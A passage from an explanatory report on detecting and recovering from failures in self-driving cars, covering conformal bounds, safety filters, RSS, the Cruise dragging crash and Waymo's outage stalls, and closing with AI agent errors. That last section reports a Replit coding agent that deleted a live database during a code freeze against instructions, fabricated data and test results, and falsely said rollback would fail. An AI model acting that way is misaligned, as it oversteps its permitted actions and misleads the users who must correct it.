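Even seven seconds before the takeover, the combined system detected more than 86% of failures, with a false-positive rate below 15%. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 140 metres in that time. But the system can detect only the kinds of problem that already appear in its records. A test driver may also take over as a precaution when the car would have handled the situation safely.

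High scores for learned monitors can also be misleading. Advani and colleagues trained a monitor for VAD that used only the car's motion, the route command (such as "turn left") and the planned path. Its AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.84 for a monitor that used VAD's internal planning features. Adding those features to the simpler monitor did not clearly improve it. The simple monitor scored 0.92 at predicting whether the planned direction would differ from the human's by more than 10 degrees, but the route command alone scored 0.80 because most such errors happen in turns. On sharply curved paths, every monitor performed close to chance. The simple monitor scored only 0.70 at predicting when VAD's plan would pass within a metre of another road user, which is closer to what a safety monitor needs to do.

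### Conformal prediction

The detectors so far produce scores with no guarantee attached. Conformal prediction uses a forecaster's past errors to calculate an error bound with a stated reliability. The most common version, split conformal prediction, has these steps:

1. Train the forecaster on one set of data.
2. Run it on K other cases, called calibration cases, and record the error in each. The error might be the distance between a pedestrian's predicted and actual positions after three seconds.
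3. Sort the K errors from smallest to largest.
4. Choose an acceptable error rate ε and calculate p = (K + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up to a whole number.
5. Use the p-th smallest error as the bound. If p is larger than K, there are too few cases and no finite bound.
6. Draw a circle with that radius around each new forecast. The pedestrian's actual position will be inside it with a probability of at least 1 − ε.

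With 199 calibration cases and an error rate of 5%, p is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the bound is the 190th smallest error. If that error is 1.2 metres, the planner keeps the car at least 1.2 metres plus its usual margin from the predicted position.

If the new case comes from the same source as the other 199, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. The chance that its rank is 190 or less is therefore 190/200, or 95%. This holds however bad the forecaster is, though a bad forecaster will have a very wide bound.

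A planner usually needs the pedestrian to stay within the bound for the whole forecast. For a forecast with 30 time steps, engineers can divide the 5% equally, giving each step an error rate of 1 in 600. The rule then gives a finite bound only if K + 1 is at least 600, so it needs at least 599 cases. With exactly 599, the bound at each step is the largest error recorded at that step, so one unusual case can make it very large.

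*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that needs less data. It takes the largest error over the whole forecast in each case and applies the rule once to those largest errors. At a 5% error rate, 19 cases are enough for a finite bound. But the radius is the same at every step, so it is usually too wide for the first second.

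The 95% is an average over all situations, so most of the misses could involve children or cyclists. It is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) gives a formula for how much the reliability varies between sets. With 199 cases and a 5% error rate, the true reliability of a particular bound is usually between about 92% and 98%.

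### When the car's own actions change the data

The proof requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases. *When Environments Shift* (2026) points out that engineers therefore can't simply reuse calibration data from training conditions after a distribution shift. The bound can cause such a shift. Suppose engineers collect calibration data with a car that passes close to pedestrians, calculate a bound and give it to the planner. The car then leaves more room, so pedestrians behave differently and the forecaster's errors change. Recalculating the bound would change the car's driving again. This is the same loop as in the navigation app whose forecasts change the traffic.

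Binny and Dixit simulated three vehicles that reacted to each other. The target miss rate was 10%, but a bound calibrated once on 1,000 cases missed 40.4% of the time. When they split the same 1,000 cases over four rounds and updated the bound and the driving after each, the miss rate was 11.0%. When they also retrained the forecaster in each round, it fell to 7.1%.

The shift can also make a bound too wide. In a test with two vehicles and a target miss rate of 15%, the bound from a single calibration missed only 0.3% of the time. The car was so cautious that it sometimes got stuck, and it reached its goal without a collision in 90.5% of runs. With repeated calibration and retraining, it did so in 97%.

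Repeated calibration settles if each change in the bound leads to a smaller change in the next one, but that isn't certain to happen. In the three-vehicle test, the bounds began to change again when Binny and Dixit ran the version without retraining for more rounds. The theoretical guarantee applies only once the process has settled.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues address those early rounds by adding a margin before each change of plan:

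new radius ≥ latest measured bound + β × (size of the change in the car's plan)

Here β is the most that other road users' paths can shift for each unit of change in the car's plan. The simulated test used a car, a pedestrian who moved away from it, and a forecaster that ignored this reaction. The target reliability was 90%. With a fixed calibration, the pedestrian's path almost never stayed within the bound. Recalibrating without the margin also failed almost completely at first, though it recovered later. With the margin, reliability stayed at the target throughout. The method needs a safe starting radius and a value for β, which are easy to set in a simulation but hard to know for real pedestrians.

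Adaptive conformal methods instead adjust the bound after every forecast. For a 5% target, a simple version could widen the bound by 9.5 centimetres after each miss and narrow it by 0.5 centimetres after each success. The changes cancel out when there are 19 successes for every miss, so over a long drive the error rate approaches 5% even if conditions change. But this is an average, so a drive with 1,000 forecasts could have most of its 50 misses at one busy junction. The method widens the bound only after a miss, which may be too late.

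*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested a failure monitor for robots that keeps learning during use. The target was to raise false alarms in 10% of successful runs. In simulation, the rate was 8% to 9% in most tests, but 19% to 37% when several conditions changed together. The monitor updated its alarm threshold only after successful runs, and it flagged 94% of failing runs. When it updated after every run instead, it came to treat signs of failure as normal and flagged only 29%. An adaptive monitor therefore needs a reliable way to tell which runs succeeded.

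### Redundant sensors

Extra sensors can catch errors that no check on a single model would reveal. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, propose three separate subsystems based on different technologies, each of which decides whether the situation is dangerous. The car follows the majority, so it misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. Let p be the highest chance that any one subsystem misses a danger, and suppose that for any two subsystems

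P(both miss) ≤ c × P(one misses) × P(the other misses)

If three subsystems vote and each is wrong with probability p, the chance that a given pair are both wrong can be written as cp², where c is 1 if their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least two subsystems are wrong, and there are three possible pairs, so the chance of this is at most 3cp². If each subsystem has a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing a danger in an hour of driving, and the errors are independent, the majority has about a 3 in 100 million chance of missing one.

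Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want fewer than one dangerous sensing error in a billion hours. Checking each subsystem separately would take about 100,000 hours of driving, compared with more than a billion to check that error rate directly.

Suppose that 1% of each subsystem's failures are shared by all three. The chance that they fail together is then 1% × 1/10,000, or 1 in a million, which corresponds to a c of about 100. That is more than 30 times the rate for independent subsystems, even though each subsystem is as reliable as before. Tests of the separate subsystems would probably not reveal the problem, because 100,000 hours of testing would have about a 90% chance of showing no shared failure. The saving in test time therefore depends on an assumption that the shorter tests can't confirm.

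Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give physical reasons for expecting c to be small. Radar works in bad weather but can misread metal objects, which don't cause problems for a camera. Fog tends to make a camera miss objects, but it makes lidar detect objects that aren't there. These are good reasons to combine different sensors, but they apply less well to the software that interprets the readings, since engineers may train all three subsystems on the same roads and with the same labels. The step that combines the results can also discard a correct reading, as when Cruise's software rejected the lidar's measurements and the car hit a bus.

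Ghosts are a safety problem too, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. If a car with the same three independent subsystems braked whenever any one of them reported danger, it would miss a danger only once in a trillion hours. But if each subsystem had the same 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting a ghost, the car would also brake for a ghost about once every 3,300 hours, compared with once every 33 million hours under majority voting.

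### Late warnings and false alarms

Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but leaves less time to act. A car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stopped lorry, and braking at 6 m/s², needs 33 metres to stop. If a warning comes 2.3 seconds before the car would hit the lorry, the car is 46 metres away and can stop in time. If the warning comes 1.1 seconds before, the car is 22 metres away and hits the lorry at about 12 metres per second.

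*EvoEye* (2026) compares how early two monitors warn of a collision in simulated scenarios, with both set to a target false-positive rate of 5%. The newer monitor warned an average of 2.3 seconds ahead in one scenario and 2.5 in another, while the older one, SelfOracle, warned 1.1 and 1.7 seconds ahead. A simple rule based on distance and closing speed gave 1.2 and 1.3 seconds of warning. These averages exclude collisions that a monitor failed to predict.

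In this comparison, a monitor had to predict danger three times in a row before it raised a warning. This rule would reduce a 5% false positive rate to about 1 in 8,000 if the errors were independent, but consecutive camera frames are so similar that whatever causes one false positive will often cause the next. Requiring more predictions in a row also makes a monitor miss more real dangers. When the rule required ten, the newer monitor detected only 34.7% of unsafe scenarios. The one-second delay before braking at Tempe was also meant to avoid false alarms.

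When failures are rare, even an accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms. If r is the share of situations that lead to a failure, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are correct = rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

The table applies this to two detectors. The first has the Munich system's rates, treated as exactly 86% for catching failures and 15% for false positives. The second is hypothetical and catches as many failures, but has a false-positive rate of only 1%.

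| Situations that lead to a failure | Correct alarms, f = 15% | Correct alarms, f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 85% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 39% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 46% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.9% |

Suppose the system checks every ten seconds and a failure follows one check in 1,000, or about one every three hours. The driver would get a false alarm nearly once a minute. A system with 89% accuracy can therefore give so many false alarms that most drivers would switch it off. The same arithmetic applies to a monitor that checks an AI agent's commands, if only one command in 10,000 is harmful.

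Counting false alarms per hour gives a better idea of how a detector would work in use. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with 162 hours of everyday driving by 150 people whose cars had driver assistance. Drivers took back control often, about 11 times an hour. When allowed one false alarm an hour, the best model caught 28% of these takeovers. It used the driver's pedal and steering inputs, and much of its success came from recognising takeovers that had already begun. When models had to predict a takeover without those inputs, at least a second before the driver acted, none caught more than 2%.

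These results are compatible with the Munich ones, because many everyday takeovers have nothing to do with a failure. A driver may simply want to leave the motorway, and nothing on the road ahead would show that. Still, these results show how much a result can depend on the detector's inputs and how many false alarms the test allows. Wang and colleagues also scored the takeover predictions that openpilot, a widely used driver-assistance program, makes while driving. On the few test routes with the necessary records, its predictions were better than chance but much worse than those of the researchers' own model.

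The right number of false alarms depends on what each one costs. Let M be the harm that an alarm would prevent if the danger is real, and F the harm of responding when it isn't. If p is the probability of danger, responding is worthwhile when

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a danger is 1,000 times as bad as slowing down for nothing, the car should slow down once the probability of danger passes about 0.1%, even though nearly all alarms at that level will be false. An unnecessary emergency stop on a busy motorway is much worse than slowing down for nothing, so the car needs stronger evidence before making one. This calculation works only if the probabilities are calibrated for the situation the car is in. False alarms are also harder to justify when a person has to respond, because each one gives them another reason to ignore the next.

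## When a crash can no longer be avoided, and how cars are kept short of that point

A warning helps only if the car can still act on it. The recoverable set contains every state from which some sequence of steering, braking and accelerating still avoids harm. A state includes everything that affects the outcome, such as the car's speed and position, the grip of the road and the movements of other road users. While the car stays inside this set, a wrong forecast may only delay it or make the ride less comfortable. Once it leaves the set, it can only make the crash less severe.

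*Safe Value Functions* (2021) gives a formal version called the viability kernel:

viability kernel = {x : some control keeps a system that starts at x out of the failure set for all time}

A system that leaves the kernel will fail within a finite time, even if nothing looks wrong when it leaves. If the failure is a crash, engineers call the states outside the kernel inevitable collision states. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) gives the example of another vehicle swerving so abruptly that every path the car can still take ends in a collision.

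These definitions differ from the recoverability parameter μ, which measures how much worse a wrong action makes the outcome if an expert then takes over. A state is in the recoverable set if some sequence of actions would avoid a crash, however hard it is to find. Suppose an oncoming van might turn across a car's path or carry straight on. Braking avoids a crash only if the van turns, and accelerating avoids one only if it doesn't. The car can avoid a crash in either case, but if it must act before it knows what the van will do, it may choose the wrong action.

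### What one second of delay costs

Take a car travelling at 20 metres per second that needs 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is

20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 6) ≈ 43 metres

If an object is 50 metres ahead, the car stops with almost 7 metres to spare. Now suppose a wrong forecast puts the object out of the car's path, and the software takes extra time to correct it:

| Extra delay | Distance left when braking starts | Result |
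|---|---|---|
| None | 40 m | Stops 6.7 m short |
| 0.33 s | 33.3 m | Stops just as it reaches the object |
| 0.5 s | 30 m | Hits it at 6.3 m/s |
| 1 s | 20 m | Hits it at 12.6 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 10 m | Hits it at 16.7 m/s |

If the car can only brake, it can still stop in time with up to a third of a second of extra delay. After that it leaves the recoverable set, and with another sixth of a second of delay, it hits the object at 6.3 metres per second. If the next lane is empty, the car may still be able to steer around the object after braking alone can no longer prevent a crash. On a wet road where it can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 77 metres to stop, so braking from 50 metres away is already too late.

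Many warning systems use the time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) reports that some researchers consider inevitable collision states a more robust measure. With the same braking figures as before, a car two seconds from a wall can stop in time at 10 metres per second, because it is 20 metres away and needs about 13. At 30 metres per second it is 60 metres away and needs 90, so it cannot stop in time. When a collision is inevitable, the car should prepare for the impact, usually by braking hard, because slower crashes do less damage.

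### Computing the boundary

Reachability analysis calculates where vehicles could be after a given time. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) describes two kinds of reachable set. A forward reachable set contains every state that a vehicle could reach from its present one. If the car's forward set never overlaps any other vehicle's during a given period, they cannot collide in that period. A backward reachable set contains every state that could lead to a collision under worst-case conditions.

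In 2017, *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* applied this kind of analysis to three cars braking in a line. The researchers fixed the cars' speeds and braking, and allowed a range of starting gaps and reaction times. In one case, their tool showed that the cars would stay at least 2 metres apart for every combination in the range. In another, it found a possible collision, with an impact speed of at most 9 metres per second between two of the cars. The results depend on a model, learned from data, of how quickly the cars' paths diverge.

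A standard way to find the backward set is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which treats driving as a game between the car and everyone else. Let l(x) be the distance to the nearest collision in state x, with negative values for states in which the vehicles overlap. The method calculates

V(x) = the smallest l that occurs if the car acts as well as possible and the others act as badly as possible

If V(x) is above zero, the car can avoid a collision whatever the others do. A computer usually finds V by laying a grid over the states and working backwards in time from the collision states.

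The main difficulty is the size of the grid. Five numbers can describe two cars (two for their relative position, one for the angle between them and one for each car's speed). With 100 grid points for each number, the grid has 10 billion states. A third car adds four more numbers and multiplies the total by 100 million. A computer that updates a billion points a second would need 10 seconds for one pass over the first grid and about 32 years for the second. Engineers can calculate small cases in advance or check the other vehicles one at a time, but separate checks can miss a state in which the car could avoid either of two vehicles but not both. Other work, including *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025), trains neural networks to approximate the solution without a grid. The network may be wrong about some states, so engineers need to verify it before they can rely on it for a guarantee.

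Worst-case analysis can also make driving impossible. An oncoming car that accelerates sideways at 3 m/s² can cross into the next lane in about 1.5 seconds, so on an ordinary two-way road nearly every passing car is a possible collision. *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2020) uses forecasts to make the method less cautious. It sorts the other car's behaviour into modes, such as a left or right turn, and calculates a safety controller for the narrower range of actions in each mode. During the drive, a forecaster and a classifier determine which controller to use. In simulations of a T-junction and a roundabout, the method largely avoided collisions between two cars and interfered less with normal driving. However, the protection depends on the forecast. If the classifier predicts a left turn and the other car turns right,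 the controller in use will be one designed for the wrong manoeuvre.

### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each planned action and overrides any that could take the car out of the recoverable set. The oldest common design, Simplex, has three parts: a capable controller that nobody has proved safe, a simpler backup controller that engineers trust, and a switch. The switch lets the capable controller drive as long as the backup could still bring the car to safety after the next action. If the backup can only brake, the switch must act while there is still room to stop, even if a skilled driver could have steered around the obstacle a moment later.

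*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* tested such a switch on one-tenth-scale F1/10 racing cars. The switch used reachability calculations that ran while the car was moving. The researchers found it hard to build a backup controller they could prove safe, so they assumed theirs was safe and studied the switch. The car also stopped completely if an obstacle came within half a metre. That distance is practical for a small car on a track, but a full-sized car at 20 metres per second would have to start braking 33 metres earlier.

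Simplex intervenes all at once. A control barrier function allows a more gradual response. Engineers choose a function h that is positive when the car has room to spare and zero at the edge of the safe region, and then require that

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α sets how fast the car may use up its margin. The rule allows almost any action when h is large, but h must not fall below zero. The filter then chooses the allowed action closest to the planned one.

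For a stationary object at distance d, h can be the distance left over after braking, d − v²/(2a), where v is the car's speed and a its strongest braking. The highest acceleration that the filter allows is then

a(αh/v − 1)

At a speed of 20 metres per second, with maximum braking of 6 m/s² and α equal to 1 per second, the car may still accelerate at up to 2 m/s² when the object is 60 metres away. It must brake at 1 m/s² or more at 50 metres, at 4 m/s² or more at 40 metres, and as hard as it can at 33 metres. This simple version leaves out reaction time, and engineers have to check that the brakes can always deliver the braking the rule requires.

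### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The paper by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that proposed majority voting between sensors also sets out driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. No set of rules can keep a car out of every crash, because a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway can do nothing if one of them drives into it. RSS is therefore designed so that a car never causes a crash and allows for reasonable mistakes by others. It states five common-sense rules mathematically: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where the view is limited, and avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

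For the first rule, the minimum safe distance behind another car is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_acc)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car might accelerate at up to a_acc during that time and then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than b_max. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last gives the distance the front car covers while stopping.

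Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a_acc = 2 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car needs 47 metres to stop and the front car 25, so the safe gap is 22 metres.

If the gap becomes too small, RSS requires the rear car to make a "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than a_acc during the response time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved by induction that a car which always does this never hits the one in front, as long as the assumptions hold. A collision can happen only after the gap has become unsafe, and a proper response from that moment keeps the cars apart. The rules also take little computation. The car works out an acceleration limit for each other vehicle separately and obeys the strictest one, so it needs no grid covering all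 of them together.

The guarantee depends on the assumed values. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed maximum of 8, a gap of 22 metres is 5 metres too short, and the rear car can hit it at nearly 8 metres per second. A higher b_max would cover this case but require larger gaps. With an unlimited b_max, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which would prevent traffic from flowing normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because they determine what one driver may assume about another.

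### When the filter receives the same wrong information

RSS concerns the decisions a car makes when its hardware and software work correctly. Suppose the vehicle ahead is a stopped lorry, but the perception software reports that it is moving at 20 metres per second. A car that follows the RSS formula correctly can then close to 22 metres when it needs a gap of 47. If the software corrects its mistake at 22 metres, the car brakes after half a second and hits the lorry at 16 metres per second.

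The barrier function has the same weakness. If perception overestimates the distance to an object by e metres, the car can satisfy the rule all the way to the object and still hit it at a speed of up to

√(2ae)

With braking of 6 m/s², an error of 1 metre allows an impact at 3.5 metres per second, and an error of 10 metres allows one at 11 metres per second. If perception misses the object, the filter does nothing, and a Simplex switch that relies on the same list of objects won't switch to its backup either. Filters therefore protect well against bad plans but do little about the perception errors that often cause them.

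One remedy is to subtract an error margin from every measured distance. The guarantee then holds again, provided the real error never exceeds the margin. The margin could come from conformal prediction, but then the guarantee holds only as often as the error stays within the margin, and a few errors may exceed it by a lot. Driving slower also helps where visibility is limited. With the reaction time and braking given earlier, a car that can detect objects only 30 metres ahead must stay below about 16 metres per second to stop in time.

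Another remedy is to give the filter its own sensors, so that a mistake in the main system does not automatically disable the check. The Volvo in the Tempe crash had such a system, its factory-fitted emergency braking, but Uber had switched it off because the radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Separate sensors help only if engineers resolve such conflicts in advance.

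### Minimal risk conditions

When a driverless car can't continue normally, its usual fallback is a minimal risk condition, which in practice means stopping somewhere stable. Philip Koopman, a vehicle-safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, explains in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that this condition is meant to reduce the risk of a crash but, despite its name, need not be the option with the least risk.

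The fallback a Cruise car used depended on how much of its ability it had lost. An analysis released by Cruise (2024) lists five degraded states. In the two mildest, the car finishes its shift or its current trip. In the third, it pulls over. In the fourth, it has partly lost its main driving system, so it slows gradually and avoids places such as junctions. In the fifth, it has lost that system completely and stops quickly in its lane.

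This ordering makes sense for a broken car on an ordinary street, but the safest place to stop also depends on what is around the car, and sometimes underneath it. The Cruise car that braked during a left turn in June 2022 stopped in the path of the oncoming Prius. A stopped car can also block an ambulance or stand on a railway crossing. In each case, the car is stable but other people may not be safe. Moving to the kerb avoids some of these dangers, but the car must first confirm that its path is clear.

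### How a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of October 2, 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross the far side of the intersection against the pedestrian signal. The table combines the timelines in Koopman's paper and in the analysis Cruise commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent.

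| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She entered the crosswalk; the Cruise car was moving at about 5.5 mph and accelerating |
| −5.3 | She left the Cruise car's lane; it had reached about 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocked her way and she stopped in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car lost track of her, then detected her only intermittently |
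| −0.78 | She landed in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car sent commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hit her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | It stopped |
| 1.83 | It began to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggered another stop |
| 8.8 | It came to rest about 6 metres further on |

The Cruise car's original forecast was right that the woman would be out of its lane by the time it arrived. The car more than doubled its speed while she was still crossing, although California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. About five seconds before the impact, the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether other road users' paths conflicted with the Cruise car's own, so it did not consider that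 the woman and the Nissan might hit each other.

Koopman and Exponent disagree about whether the car could have avoided the pedestrian. Exponent calculated that the car had to command braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact to prevent contact, which left no time to recognise her after she landed. It concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's crash. Koopman replies that the car could physically have stopped, and his view fits the figures better. When the Nissan struck her, the Cruise car was about 23 metres from the later point of impact and moving at 17.6 mph. With a half-second reaction and braking of 5 m/s², it would have stopped in about 10 metres. Exponent's conclusion is more convincing for human drivers. It estimated that they would need two to three seconds to react to such an unexpected hazard at night, plus more than a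 second to brake.

The software decided how to respond to a collision based on the object's tracked position just before impact. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. After a side impact, the car was supposed to stop in the outermost lane, whereas after a frontal one it would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was.

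The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software decided the car had to move. The car started again a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged her at up to 7.7 mph. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. The wheels slipped as her body resisted the movement. After several seconds, the system treated the difference in the wheels' rotation as a fault and stopped the car. If it had not, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres.

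When choosing what to do after a collision, the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person, so misclassification did not determine this response, unlike in Tempe. The right response depended on the object's position, and the software had no rule that made the car wait when that position was in doubt. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking. Koopman suggests that public criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged the company to design them to move out of the way so quickly.

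Cruise's handling of the crash made the consequences worse for the company. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators the next day. Cruise's staff tried to play the full video at those meetings, but poor internet connections interfered with several showings, and the staff did not mention the dragging. The law firm that reviewed these events found no proof that the staff meant to mislead anyone. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and Cruise paused its driverless fleet nationwide two days later.

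In November the company recalled the collision-detection software in 950 vehicles. The software update addressed the second movement, and Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) states that with the update the car would have stayed still. Cruise also created the post of chief safety officer, and its chief executive and several other leaders left. Beyond this update, Koopman recommends that cars slow down for people in their path, treat a nearby crash as a danger in itself, and wait briefly for remote staff before moving after a collision.

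A later Waymo crash in Santa Monica shows the more cautious response. According to the NTSB, the car hit a student and stopped in its lane almost immediately. The student, who had minor injuries, walked to the kerb. A remote worker in Michigan called the emergency services and later instructed the car to move to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came. This case was easier because the student was visibly clear of the car, but a person still took part in the decision to move.

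### The San Francisco power failure

Waiting for a person can also go wrong. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a sudden rise in these requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer stood in the road.

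*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Other accounts give a figure of more than 1,500 stalled cars, but the number of cars may be lower because one car may have stopped several times. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, counted at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand. At least three cars directly hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and obstructing firefighters going to two fires, including the one at the substation.

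The emergency services also had trouble reaching the company. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as trouble began. The two causes call for different remedies, but they are connected, because cars that needed less confirmation from the remote staff would have put less strain on them.

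Waymo gave its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. It also trained more hotline staff and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. But at a hearing in March 2026, its representatives would not say how long the cars had blocked traffic or when the company would have more capacity to respond.

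New California rules that followed in April require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and let local officials close an area to driverless cars electronically, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that companies must direct their cars to leave such an area within two minutes. The rules should make it easier to clear a street for a fire engine, but they set no time limit for answering the cars' own requests for help, which is where the December backlog began.

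Stoppages have continued. After Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on July 4, 2026, San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*). Later that month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reported on proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders. Better handling of dark traffic lights did not help in November, when several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams, and Waymo paused its service in the city again (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

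### What remote assistance can correct

Remote assistance is too slow for most driving errors. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car had started to pull over about three seconds before they connected. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 100 metres in five seconds. A remote worker can therefore help only if the car has already dealt with the immediate danger and can wait safely for an answer.

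The number of remote workers also limits how quickly cars can get help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote workers for about 3,000 cars. If all 70 are on duty and each request takes a minute, they can keep up as long as each car requests help no more than once every 43 minutes. If an outage leads 1,000 of the cars to request help every ten minutes, 100 requests arrive each minute and the staff can answer only 70. After half an hour, 900 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait about 13 minutes. Real delays could grow faster, because a stalled car blocks others, which may then request help too.

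Waymo told the hearing that it can add staff when demand rises. This would work for a gradual increase, such as a busy weekend, but a power cut affects every junction in an area at once. Extra staff kept for such an event would be idle most of the time. It is probably cheaper and more reliable to reduce the number of requests that the cars need to send, as Waymo did for dark signals, and to suspend the service early when requests rise sharply.

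Within these limits, a remote worker can correct some errors well. They can recognise an unusual scene, confirm that a signal is dark, suggest a route around an obstacle or call an ambulance. These tasks require judgement about what the car's sensors have recorded, and a minute's delay often does little harm. But San Francisco's fire department told the hearing that remote workers sometimes couldn't move a stalled car at all, so firefighters had to. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Someone may have to move them in a particular order, which is hard if the system handles each car's request separately.

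Remote assistance also depends on the car requesting it. The Cruise car did not wait for advice because its software had already chosen a response, and a car that fails to recognise a closed lane will not request help with it. The connection can fail too. The December outage affected mobile networks as well as traffic lights, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block roads after an earthquake, flood or fire. A car that has lost contact needs to be able to clear the road without help, but it must first check that nobody is in its way or underneath it.

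## Correcting and undoing the errors of AI agents

Unlike a car in traffic, a software agent can usually wait for help, and engineers can often restore its files and records to an earlier state. But some of an agent's actions affect people and systems outside its control, and restoring a saved copy can't undo those actions.

### Restorable, compensable and final actions

Agent actions fall into three classes, depending on what it takes to undo them:

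| Class | Examples | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restorable | Editing a file that has a backup, renaming an account | Put the saved state back | Lost time, and later work based on the wrong version |
| Compensable | Charging a customer, booking a room | Take a second action that offsets the first, such as a refund | Fees, delays and inconvenience |
| Final | Sending a message that someone reads, disclosing a secret, deleting data that has no copy | Nothing undoes it | The harm, though later action may limit it |

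An engineer can change a leaked password to prevent further use, but can't take back what someone has already read with it.

An action can change from restorable to final over time. An email is restorable while it waits in an outbox and becomes final once the recipient has read it. A deletion becomes final when the last backup expires.

In July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, Jason Lemkin's network for software companies. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent did this during a code freeze, after repeated instructions not to change anything, and also produced fake data and test results. It then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. The engineer Vanlightly writes that Lemkin ran the rollback anyway and got the data back, while Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, but in both accounts the data could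 be restored. The false statement about rollback could have done more lasting damage than the deletion, because a user who believed it might have given up on the data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced better rollback, a planning-only mode and automatic separation of development databases from live ones. The separation is probably the most reliable of these changes, because an agent can't delete a live database it has no access to.

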